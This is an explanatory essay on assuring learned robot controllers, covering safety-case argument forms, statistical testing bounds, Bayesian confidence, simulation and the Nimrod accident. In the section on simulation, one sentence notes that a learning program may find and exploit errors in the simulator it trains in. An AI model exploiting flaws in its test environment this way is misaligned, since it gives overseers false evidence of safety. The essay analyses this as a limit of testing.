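Harper's use of Popper rests on this division between design science and natural science. A proof in design science holds for all time for the version of the program it covers, whereas a theory in natural science can only stay "valid for another day". Harper warned his colleagues not to reject useful theories of behaviour by demanding the kind of proof that only design science can supply. He accepted that they needed reliability statistics, but thought that when a theory had survived enough tests was a separate, qualitative question.

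Harper's thesis is hard to reconcile with this, because he objects there that inductive inference is "not logically conclusive". In 2000 he had held that conclusive answers to questions of natural science are neither possible nor necessary, and whether a robot will hit someone in a real corridor is such a question. By that standard, inconclusiveness can't disqualify learned controllers unless it also disqualifies derived ones.

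The two texts can be reconciled, although Harper doesn't spell out how. Newton's mechanics has survived more than three centuries of tests, and a controller derived from it benefits from all of them. The claim that an evolved network always brakes in time has survived only the trials of that network. Both controllers may lack conclusive support, but the derived one has far more support. This advantage is only partial, because the derived controller still needs its own tests of the brakes and sensors, and the evolved robot also obeys Newton's laws. The stopping-distance formula therefore applies to the evolved robot as well, but its developers lack a tested theory of which commands the network will issue.

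Harper's own plans included an inductive step of this kind. His stability proofs hold only while environmental disturbances stay within certain bounds. He suggested using historical data to model how often disturbances of each size occur, and so estimate how often they would exceed the bounds. If that environmental risk were large, he saw little point in reducing the system's internal failure probability below about a tenth of it. He left this work for after the thesis. The resulting risk estimate would have relied on his deductive proofs and on the assumption that past frequencies would continue.

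### What ten thousand trials can establish

Statisticians have a more precise reply to the reasoning objection. They accept that trials can't prove a general claim, and calculate how far wrong an estimate based on them is likely to be. Suppose that a frozen controller fails in an unknown fraction p of approaches, and that developers observe the fraction p̂ in n independent trials. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for any margin ε greater than zero,

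P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The left-hand side is the probability that the trials understate the failure rate by ε or more. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives a margin of ε = √(ln 20 / 2n). With 10,000 trials, the margin is √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.012, so the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by at most about 1.2 percentage points. If the robot touched the mannequin in 30 of the trials, or 0.3%, the developers can claim a true rate of no more than about 1.5%.

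The 95% describes the procedure. If developers repeated the whole exercise many times, with new trials each time, the bound would fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of cases. Hoeffding's result assigns no probability to the theory that this robot is safe, so even a follower of Popper could accept it as a rule for rejecting claims that the failure rate is high. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials, and a hospital would want a failure rate far below 1.5%.

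The calculation also assumes that the developers fixed the controller before the trials began. If a program used the same trials to choose the controller, the bound has to hold for every controller it could have chosen, and the margin becomes √(ln(20N) / 2n), where N is the number of possible controllers. Suppose each candidate is a string of a hundred numbers, as in Floreano and Mondada's experiment, and each number takes one of 256 values. There are then 2⁸⁰⁰ possible controllers. If the program scores every candidate on the same 10,000 simulated approaches, the margin is about 16.7 percentage points. With a million such numbers, the margin is far above 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. Learning theorists call such results generalisation bounds and have devised tighter ones, but the developers can simply freeze the winner and run 10,000 fresh trials, which brings the margin back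 to 1.2 points.

Hoeffding's theorem is deductive, so the argument from the trials to the bound is valid. But it is sound only if approaches in service come from the same distribution as those in the trials, which is an empirical premise. A robot tested in June may meet people in long dark coats in January, or the hospital may open a ward with glass doors. The trials can't prove that such changes won't happen or won't matter, for the reason Hume gave.

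A proof that a derived controller always brakes in time also needs empirical premises, such as a minimum braking rate. In Harper's favour, a technician can check the braking rate on a wet floor in an afternoon, and if it is too low, everyone knows which step of the argument has failed. Nobody can fully check the premise about distributions, because it covers everything in the robot's future that could affect its behaviour. However, a derivation needs many separate premises, and the engineer may have left one out.

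### Controllers that report their own uncertainty

Another reply is to accept that learning is inductive and try to measure the uncertainty case by case. In *Bayesian Inductively Learned Modules for Safety Critical Systems* (2003), published a year before Harper's thesis, Fieldsend, Bailey and colleagues studied classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category. A Bayesian program combines the answers of many classifiers, whereas a conventional learning program uses only one. It weights each classifier by its prior plausibility and by how well it accounts for the data, and it reports low confidence where the plausible classifiers disagree.

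Fieldsend and colleagues used a sampling method, reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo, that can move between simpler and more complex classifiers. They compared several types of classifier on data that included medical trauma cases, and developed a way to mark regions where the classification is uncertain. They also examined the trade-off between a model's complexity and the spread of its predicted probabilities. On the hospital robot, a module like this could give a 60% probability that the shape ahead is a person, and a separate rule could stop the robot whenever the classification is uncertain.

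This helps with cases that the program can identify as doubtful. But the reported confidence depends on the prior weights and on the range of classifiers the designers allowed. If every classifier under consideration makes the same mistake about a child crouching beside a bed, they will agree, and the module will report high confidence in a wrong answer. Even a reliable confidence level for detecting a person doesn't establish that the robot will stop in time, because that also depends on the controller.

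### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show why every such method needs assumptions from outside the data. Suppose a robot can meet ten kinds of situation and has behaved safely in the eight its developers have tried. It may be safe or unsafe in each of the other two, which leaves four possibilities. If all four are equally likely, each untried situation has an even chance of being safe, regardless of the eight successes. David Wolpert proved a general version for learning programs in 1996. A year later, he and William Macready proved a counterpart for search. Averaged over all possible scoring functions, an evolutionary program does no better than random guessing, provided neither tries the same candidate twice.

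These results don't contradict Hoeffding's bound, which covers approaches drawn from the same distribution as the trials, whereas the forecasters were predicting only untried situations. If the two untried situations are rare enough, the robot could fail in both every time and still satisfy the bound. That should worry an assessor, because the robot may kill somebody in a rare situation.

The theorems also give no special support to deductive design. An engineer who uses a model to predict an untried situation is assuming that the model holds there. Nobody believes that all possibilities are equally likely, since testing would then be pointless. The theorems show that someone has to assume some possibilities are likelier than others. An engineer who derives a controller writes many of these assumptions down, whereas in a learned controller they are implicit in the network's layout, the search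 method and the choice of training situations, and the developers may not know what they are.

Norton thinks the problem of induction seemed insoluble because philosophers assumed that universal, formal rules govern inductive inference. In his view there are no such rules, and facts about the subject justify each inference. For example, a frozen network with no memory and no clock always gives the same command for the same readings. Anyone who knows that can dismiss the theory that the network will respond differently to the same readings next March, although no trial could refute that theory today. A sceptic will ask how people know such facts, and part of the answer will be more induction.

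On this view, the assessor can still ask which facts justify extending the results from the positions the developers tested to the positions in between. For a derived controller, the engineer can cite the equations of motion and the measured braking rate. The developers of an evolved controller need some fact about how the network responds to readings it has never received, which the record of its trials doesn't contain.

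## What kind of argument a safety case is

Harper's fourth premise is that induction gives designers no conclusive reason for any general statement about a learned controller. That is a problem for certification only if a safety case needs conclusive reasons, or at least better ones than induction can give. Some official wording suggests that it does. Slides by the computer scientist John Rushby (2017) quote a British defence standard that asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case. Koopman (2024), a specialist in self-driving cars, defines a safety case as containing a "compelling, comprehensible, and sound argument".

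"Valid" and "sound" are logicians' terms, but engineers also use them loosely to mean well founded. Rushby gives a reason to read "valid" loosely in the standard. Most standards require less work for parts that pose less risk. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D, three levels below. Rushby observes that if the most critical software has a valid case, the cases at lower levels must be less valid or not valid at all. Logical validity doesn't come in degrees, so "valid" must have another meaning in a standard that requires less validity for less critical parts.

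### A case for the docking robot

The table sets out a small safety case for the hospital robot. A step is deductive if anyone who accepts the supporting claims must accept the conclusion. It is a judgement if somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

| | Claim | Support | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot injures nobody while docking at up to one metre per second | Claims 2, 3 and 4 | Deductive |
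| 2 | Docking can injure people only by collision or electric shock | Hazard analysis | Judgement |
| 3 | The robot never drives into anybody | Claims 5 to 8 | Deductive |
| 4 | The charging contacts never give anybody a shock | Electrical tests | Judgement |
| 5 | The sensors report everybody in the robot's path at least three metres ahead | Sensor trials | Judgement |
| 6 | The controller commands full braking before a reported person is within 1.5 metres | Trials, or a proof | Judgement |
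| 7 | The brakes act within 0.2 seconds and slow the robot by at least half a metre per second squared | Brake tests | Judgement |
| 8 | Nobody enters the robot's path or walks towards it within 1.5 metres while it is moving | Observation of the corridor | Judgement |

Claim 3 follows from claims 5 to 8 by arithmetic. The robot travels at most 0.2 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre while they slow it, so it stops at least 0.3 metres short of the person. Claim 1 follows from claims 2, 3 and 4, but only because claim 2 rules out other kinds of injury, such as tripping over the charging cable.

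Claim 8 is the weakest, because patients do step out of doorways. Gleirscher and colleagues had to make a similar assumption in their proof about emergency braking, that nothing occupies the planned route within the robot's minimum braking distance. If an assessor rejected claim 8, the developers could slow the robot to 0.3 metres per second. It would then stop within 15 centimetres, so they would need to assume much less about patients.

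The method of making the controller matters most for claim 6. The developers of an evolved controller would support the claim with trials, while an engineer who derived the controller could offer a proof. The proof option is still listed as a judgement in the table, because somebody has to decide that the proof covers the installed program and that the proof software is reliable. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise treats a proof that a program meets its specification as a calculation that engineers do outside the case and then submit as evidence.

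A safety case can also be entirely deductive and worthless. Gleirscher and colleagues began with a model of their robot that had a single variable, recording whether the robot had harmed anything. The variable started as false and no movement in the model could change it, so it follows that the robot never causes harm. They admit this argument is not "anywhere near a compelling or meaningful one", and they added locations, other objects and braking in later versions. They also say that such a model needs a separate argument, perhaps based on experiments, that it faithfully represents the real robot and its surroundings.

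### Arguments that new facts can overturn

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought logicians were wrong to treat mathematical proof as the standard for all arguments. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he took the law courts as his model instead. In his account, a practical argument moves from data to a claim using a warrant, a general rule that justifies the step. The warrant has its own support, called backing. The claim usually has a qualifier such as "presumably", and the arguer may list rebuttals, circumstances in which the warrant would not apply.

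For claim 7, the data might be 500 satisfactory brake tests. The warrant is that brakes that pass these tests will perform equally well in service, and its backing is the hospital's experience with other trolleys. The conclusion is that the brakes will presumably work, unless the floor is wet or the pads have worn down. An argument like this is defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn it even if all the data are correct. For example, finding a leaking pipe above the corridor would undermine the conclusion without showing that any of the tests was wrong.

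Kelly's work fits this view. The Goal Structuring Notation, which he helped develop and many engineers use to draw safety cases, shows how claims support one another and where the author has made assumptions, but it does not require the lower claims to guarantee the higher ones. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) say the steps in current safety cases are often inductive, meaning that the lower claims strongly support the higher ones without ensuring them. *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, uses Toulmin's scheme to judge whether machines that learn will do their jobs where people deploy them.

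If safety cases are defeasible, they all have the property that premise 4 describes. An assessor who follows Toulmin can still ask the developers of an evolved controller what backs their warrant for positions they haven't tested.

### Deductive steps on top of weighed evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing safety cases and similar arguments about other properties such as security. Every step from claims to a further claim should be deductive. They argue that if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the higher one, either the step is a fallacy or some claims are missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their remedy is to add whatever would make the step deductive as a side-claim. Claim 2 is the side-claim for the step that leads to claim 1. Developers may leave a step inductive early in a project, but they should mark it with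 a side-claim that something is missing.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat evidence differently, because logic cannot settle how much a set of brake tests is worth. They first ask what the developers measured and then what it means for safety. They illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Aircraft that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 around the engines. Because the counts covered only aircraft that had survived, the statistician Abraham Wald concluded that aircraft hit in the engines had not come back, and advised armouring the engines rather than the fuselage.

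To weigh evidence, they ask how well it distinguishes a claim from its negation. One of the measures they recommend comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. People estimate the probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby often accept rough estimates such as "confident" or "surprised".

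Bloomfield and Rushby set a high standard for the finished case, which they call indefeasibility. The developers must have investigated every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that this standard doesn't require certainty. Some uncertainty about the world and the evidence always remains, and somebody has to set a threshold that balances confidence against cost. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept weaker evidence for less critical systems, but they would still want deductive steps.

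The 2025 report also changes how they calculate confidence. They used to multiply the confidence in the lower claims to get the confidence in the higher one. In the docking case, 95% confidence in each of the six claims that rest directly on evidence would give 0.95⁶, or about 74%, for claim 1. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the results are always very low near the top and hardly depend on the argument's structure. Their new method accounts for why a claim has several supports. For instance, two different kinds of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence in it. They regard these numbers as optional, to be calculated only after people have checked the logic and looked for objections.

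It is easy to make a step deductive by adding premises. The developers of an evolved controller could add the side-claim "if the controller braked in all 10,000 trials, it will brake for anybody". Claim 6 then follows deductively from the trial results, but all the doubt is now in the side-claim. This shows an assessor which claim to question, but the trials still don't prove that the controller will brake for anybody. Premises in Assurance 2.0 only have to be "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is only reasonable or plausible too.

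Other users of the approach are less strict about the steps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) allows a case to mix deductive and inductive steps, and counts it as logically sound if the deductive steps are valid and each inductive step passes a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance.

### Confidence by removing doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, complained that engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case justifies. They proposed judging confidence by the doubts that the developers had identified and removed. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who wanted to establish theories by refuting the reasons they might be false. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". The method is now called eliminative argumentation,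 and the doubts are called defeaters.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. For claim 7 about the brakes, they might be:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, such as brake pads that wear out within a month.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty timer on the test track.
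- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The testers may have used an empty robot, for example, so that accurate results reveal little about a loaded one.

Proofs are open to doubt as well. *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, where Goodenough and his colleagues worked, explains how to use a proof in a safety case and attach a doubt about the model the proof relies on.

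The original proposal reported confidence as the number of doubts resolved and the number identified. A team that has resolved six of nine doubts about the brakes has a score of 6|9. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence grows with each resolved doubt. That makes the score easy to inflate. If the team adds ten silly doubts and dismisses them all, the score becomes 16|19, although the three serious doubts remain. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and proposes that developers record each doubt's severity and their reasons for including or dismissing it, so that reviewers can check them.

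Recent work has also tried to help engineers think of doubts. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports on using large language models to generate them. Bloomfield and Rushby have built eliminative argumentation into Assurance 2.0, where an author can support "the system is safe" by refuting "the system is unsafe". They cite a report that eliminative argumentation has been used successfully on real systems, including the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

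Resolving every doubt on a list establishes the claim only if the list is complete, which nobody can prove. This is a bigger problem for an evolved controller, because its developers have no written list of assumptions to check for doubts.

### Trying to break the claim

Michael Wagner, a roboticist who built autonomous vehicles, noticed the same difficulty as Harper but drew a different conclusion. In the abstract of a talk at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, he wrote that self-driving cars rely heavily on inductive inference and complex software. He thought neither could be handled by traditional techniques that focus on collecting enough evidence to confirm that a system is safe. He and his colleague Philip Koopman proposed borrowing Popper's falsificationism rather than avoiding induction. Engineers would state a safety claim precisely and then do their best to refute it.

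Koopman and Wagner worked on the first step by writing safety requirements as rules that a simple program can check. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), they observe that a careful definition of "safe" also provides the pass and fail criteria for tests. For the second step, a program feeds the software unusual inputs to see what breaks it. According to Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015), a listener's account of a talk by Wagner, common causes of failure include infinite values, out-of-date readings and clocks that run backwards. Software failures depend on the range of inputs the software receives as well as on how long it runs.

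Claim 6 illustrates the difference. Developers looking for confirmation might send the robot down its usual corridor a hundred times, with a mannequin in plain view, and record a hundred successes when it brakes correctly every time. Developers attempting a refutation would write the claim as a rule that whenever the sensors report a person within 1.5 metres, the brake command must already be at full. They would then look for readings that break the rule, any one of which would refute the claim. They might try two people at once, a person at the very edge of the sensors' view, or a reading that arrives half a second late.

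Suppose a sound controller passes every trial, while a defective one fails one in a thousand ordinary approaches and one in twenty difficult ones. The defective controller would pass a hundred ordinary approaches with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so a clean record is only 1.1 times as likely from a sound controller as from a defective one. Good's measure, the base-ten logarithm of this ratio, is 0.04. The defective controller would pass a hundred difficult approaches with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a clean record is about 170 times as likely from a sound controller, and Good's measure is 2.2.

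The second figure is impressive only if the developers guessed correctly where the defect lies. A controller that fails only when three people walk side by side would pass both sets of trials. Automated searches reduce this guesswork. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "falsification" to mean finding disturbances in a simulated environment that make a system fail. Anthony Corso, the survey's first author, told Stanford HAI that confidence grows the longer such a search runs without finding a failure. That is reasonable, but it is an inductive inference of the kind Popper rejected.

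Falsification also suits some claims better than others. A single crash refutes "the robot never drives into anybody", but it doesn't refute a claim that crashes are very rare. Koopman makes this point about fleets of self-driving cars on his blog, Safe Autonomy. If a safety case allows one incident of a certain kind in 100 million, an incident may be the one allowed, and engineers should check the fleet's history for a trend. Corso thinks searching for any failure at all is appropriate for aviation but too strict for cars in cities, where somebody can always step off the kerb too late for any driver to stop.

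### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

An earlier fatal accident illustrates Wagner's complaint about confirming evidence. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the fire, and Haddon-Cave thought that a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

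Nancy Leveson generalised the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias, and she thought safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and have them written by people who know the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases".

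Eliminative argumentation adopts much of Leveson's advice. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks its engineers to record every doubt about a product's safety and argue that the product is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a countercase, in which a separate team argues against the main claim and needs only one strong objection to succeed. They also value outside reviewers, but note that these usually arrive late and only occasionally. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias among the doubts that authors should consider.

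These replies make sense, but they come mostly from people who developed or adopted the methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the systematic use of defeaters still needs evaluation. A team that believes its aircraft is safe can also fill in a list of doubts carelessly. The Nimrod was designed by engineers, not evolved, so the disaster isn't evidence against learned controllers in particular. It does weaken the argument that a machine is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet, and that argument is tempting when a controller has a long record but nobody can explain how it works.

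### What remains of premise 4

None of these accounts requires a whole safety case to be deductive. Assurance 2.0 comes closest, but its deduction starts from claims that people have accepted after weighing evidence, including any proof about the controller. Induction gives no conclusive reason to trust a learned controller, as Harper says, but neither does any safety case for a physical robot, whatever its controller. Premise 4 as he worded it therefore can't exclude learned controllers.

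Bloomfield and Rushby offer his side a better argument. They write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding of how the given system works", along with its hazards and the measures against them. In 2020 they observed safety cases "floundering" with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. An evolved network that nobody can explain fails the requirement for understanding, even with an excellent test record. However, they were writing mainly about conventional systems whose developers follow rational design principles, and they deal with machine learning in separate papers.

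Engineers do write structured safety arguments about learned components. Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, used one to evaluate the risks of a learned system that monitors data from a robotic arm in human spaceflight. The argument covers false alarms, detection rates and the danger that operators will trust the system too much. The system monitors the arm but does not steer it, so it is a less demanding test of such arguments than a controller would be.

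Premise 4 is easier to defend as the claim that developers who can't explain why their controller works have little besides trials to support claim 6. This version doesn't cover a learning classifier system with a few readable rules, or a network that somebody has since analysed.

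## How much testing a safety claim needs

Harper objects that developers can assure a learned controller only by statistical testing and would need an impractical amount of it. The amount depends on the failure rate they want to claim.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a frozen controller fails dangerously at an unknown average rate of λ per hour, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If λ were p or higher, that probability would be at most e^(−pT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developers need a clean record so long that an unacceptable controller would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

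e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

A hospital that wants less than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours therefore needs about 30,000 failure-free hours. Ten robots running day and night would complete them in about four months. The same rule works for trials, so if a robot approaches people 10,000 times without touching anybody, the results support a claim of less than 3 failures in 10,000, or 0.03%. This is much tighter than the 1.2 percentage point margin from Hoeffding's bound, which doesn't depend on the failure rate the developers observe.

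One failure during the test raises the total time needed from about 3/p hours to about 4.74/p, and a second raises it to about 6.3/p. A controller whose true failure rate is exactly p has only a 5% chance of running 3/p hours without a failure, while one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. To be likely to pass without a failure, a team therefore has to build a controller much safer than it intends to claim.

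### Where one in a billion comes from

The target usually quoted for aircraft is one failure per billion hours. Harper traced it in his 2000 position paper to AMJ 25.1309, guidance from the European airworthiness authorities on systems for large aircraft. The authorities started from the accident record, in which large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. The authorities assumed that a new type of aircraft has about a hundred possible system failures that could cause such an accident, and shared the allowance equally among them:

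(10⁻⁶ × 10%) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If each of the hundred failures occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, the new type should be no more dangerous than the aircraft already in service. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this for just one of the hundred takes about 3 billion flight hours without that failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for a thousand.

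Harper pointed out that this reasoning assumes a pilot who deals with the environment. The authorities left the other nine tenths of the accidents out of the calculation because human error, bad weather and other causes outside the systems accounted for them. Yet Harper noted that the automatic systems of 2000 could already cause failures that once only a pilot or an air traffic controller could.

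Harper's point about the pilot suggests that one in a billion may be the wrong target for an autonomous controller. If a controller took over responsibility for the other nine tenths of accidents and merely matched the existing record, it would be allowed 9 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, and the zero-failure rule would require about 3.3 million hours of testing. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would cover that in just over a year. The public might reasonably demand a better record, and somebody would have to approve the controller before it flew those hours. But the required testing is impossible only for some targets, and a hospital robot that moves at walking pace doesn't obviously need the same target as an airliner's elevators.

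### The same objection to hand-written programs

The best-known statement of the testing objection, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), concerns ordinary programs for controlling aircraft, reactors and weapons, not learned ones. The two NASA engineers considered a requirement that a system fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an expected 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and they thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

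Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. The first was a reliability growth model, for which engineers test a program, repair each fault they find, and extrapolate from the improvement so far. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these rates implied that the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

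The other approach is to have several teams write the same program independently and use the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. To show that coincident failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program.

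Like Harper and Winfield's 1994 complaint, these results count against learned controllers in particular only if engineers have other evidence for conventional software, and they do have some. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets objectives for how developers plan, review and test a program, and doesn't require them to measure its failure rate. Ladkin (2005), who had taken part in the mailing-list debate, advised engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate.

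However, nobody has measured how much safety this other evidence provides. Butler and Finelli observed that experiments can compare methods such as formal verification and voting only on programs that fail fairly often. For programs that hardly ever fail, the choice of method must rest on extrapolation or "nonexperimental reasoning". A programmer can give reasons for each design decision, which is an advantage over a trained network, but those reasons don't establish that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

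### Combining tests with other evidence

The zero-failure rule ignores everything an assessor knows before the tests begin. A Bayesian assessor describes that knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate and updates it as the tests proceed. One convenient choice is the density b·e^(−bλ), where a larger b expresses more confidence that the rate is low. After T failure-free hours, her confidence that the rate is below p becomes

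1 − e^(−p(b + T)).

The earlier evidence therefore counts as b extra hours of failure-free testing.

Suppose the target for the hospital robot is again one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. The assessor has studied the brake design and the record of an older model, and is 80% confident that the new robot meets the target. That corresponds to a b of about 16,100 hours. To reach 95% she needs 30,000 hours in all, so the developers have to run another 13,900 hours of tests, less than half of what they would need without the other evidence.

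Prior confidence saves much less testing when the claimed failure rate is one in a billion per hour. An assessor who starts 80% confident still needs 1.4 billion hours of testing to reach 95%. If she starts at 94%, she needs 182 million hours, or about 21,000 years. She must be almost completely convinced before the tests start, because no feasible test will change her mind by much.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if an assessor has practically no other evidence, a system that has run for T hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another T hours without failing. This is the case where b is zero in the formula above. For example, a hospital that knows only that its robot ran for a year without failing should put the chance of a second year without failure at about 50%. They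 concluded that testing can support only modest claims, and that other kinds of evidence were too weak to support stronger ones.

The shape of the distribution can also commit an assessor to strong beliefs without her noticing. With the density above, if she is 80% confident that the rate is below a tenth of the target, she must also be more than 99.9999% confident that it is below the target. She may have no reason to be that confident. Strigini and others at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the belief she can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with it.

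In this example, the least favourable distribution puts 80% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the target and the remaining 20% just above the target. The developers then need about 17,300 failure-free hours to bring her confidence to 95%. If she can defend only the belief that the robot has an 80% chance of meeting the target, the true failure rate might be just below the target or just above it. Failure-free hours can't distinguish these two cases, so her guaranteed confidence stays at 80% however long the tests last.

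Conservative assessors therefore concede that testing alone is not enough. They also need a reason from outside the tests to believe that the controller is substantially better than required. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Xingyu Zhao and colleagues similarly found that prior knowledge can substantially reduce the road testing a car needs if its design justifies strong expectations of safety beforehand.

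This gives Harper's side a respectable argument, because a proof can support a belief that the controller has no dangerous fault. An assessor who is 90% confident of that can put the chance of a failure-free lifetime at 90% or more, however long the lifetime is. The developers of an unexplained network would need some other ground for such a belief. If an analyst could provide one by examining the finished network, the developers could use the same calculation.

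### Simulation and accelerated testing

Developers can also try to accumulate test hours faster by running simulations. If 10,000 simulated robots run at a hundred times normal speed, they complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. Butler and Finelli had already calculated that the expected time for accelerated testing is proportional to the number of inputs a system receives per hour of service and to the time needed to test each one. Assuming a tenth of a second per test, they found that a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while a system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years.

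They didn't think this helped much with real-time control, because nobody can slow down a flight controller's inputs. Tests can also take longer than actual operation, since someone has to check whether each answer was correct. But some parts of a robot act only rarely. If patients step out in front of the hospital robot once a day on average, its developers can test its reaction thousands of times in the few days it would take to see a few real cases.

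Suppose that somebody steps out from a doorway less than two metres ahead of a robot in one docking approach in 10,000. To show by ordinary trials that fewer than one approach in 10 million ends in a collision with such a person, the developers would need 30 million approaches without such a collision. They could instead stage the doorway event 3,000 times. If the robot stops every time, they can claim that it fails in less than one event in 1,000. Multiplying that by the one in 10,000 gives the same limit of one collision in 10 million approaches. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Shuo Feng and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for dangerous moments by training simulated drivers to provoke a self-driving car, and reports that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster.

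The reduction in testing depends on knowing how often people step out of doorways. If they do so in one approach in 1,000, the true collision rate could be ten times the claimed one. The staged tests also provide no information about collisions that begin in other ways.

Simulation has the same weakness on a larger scale. If the programmers wrongly assume that glass doors reflect the range sensor's beam perfectly, the simulated robot will stop for every glass door in 3 billion hours, but the real one may hit the first it meets. More simulated hours can't reveal this mistake, because every hour contains it. To claim a real failure rate of one in a billion, the developers would need to show that such errors cause fewer failures than that, and measuring this on real robots would take the billions of hours they were trying to avoid. A learning program may also find and exploit such errors if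 it trains in the same simulator. Simulation is still a good way to find faults, since a simulated collision gives the developers something to investigate on the real robot.

### When the controller or its surroundings change

These calculations apply to one version of the controller. When programmers fix a conventional program, they can sometimes argue that a change to the docking module can't affect the module that avoids people, and so keep some of the earlier evidence. But retraining a neural network may change connection strengths throughout it, so a network retrained to handle drip stands may respond differently to wheelchairs. Developers can't rule this out without testing or analysing the new version.

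A strict assessor would restart the count of failure-free hours from zero after each retraining. A Bayesian assessor could count some of the old version's hours toward the new one. If she counted ten old hours as one new hour, 30,000 failure-free hours would become 3,000. But she would have to justify that ratio, and she couldn't do so from a record of failure-free hours. A controller that learns in service is harder still to assess. Butler and Finelli noted that when a failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for every moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

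Earlier test hours can also stop counting as evidence of safety when a robot moves to new surroundings. For example, 30,000 hours of testing with adult patients would not count as testing on a children's ward.

### The record of driverless cars

The zero-failure rule requires less testing for cars than for aircraft. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

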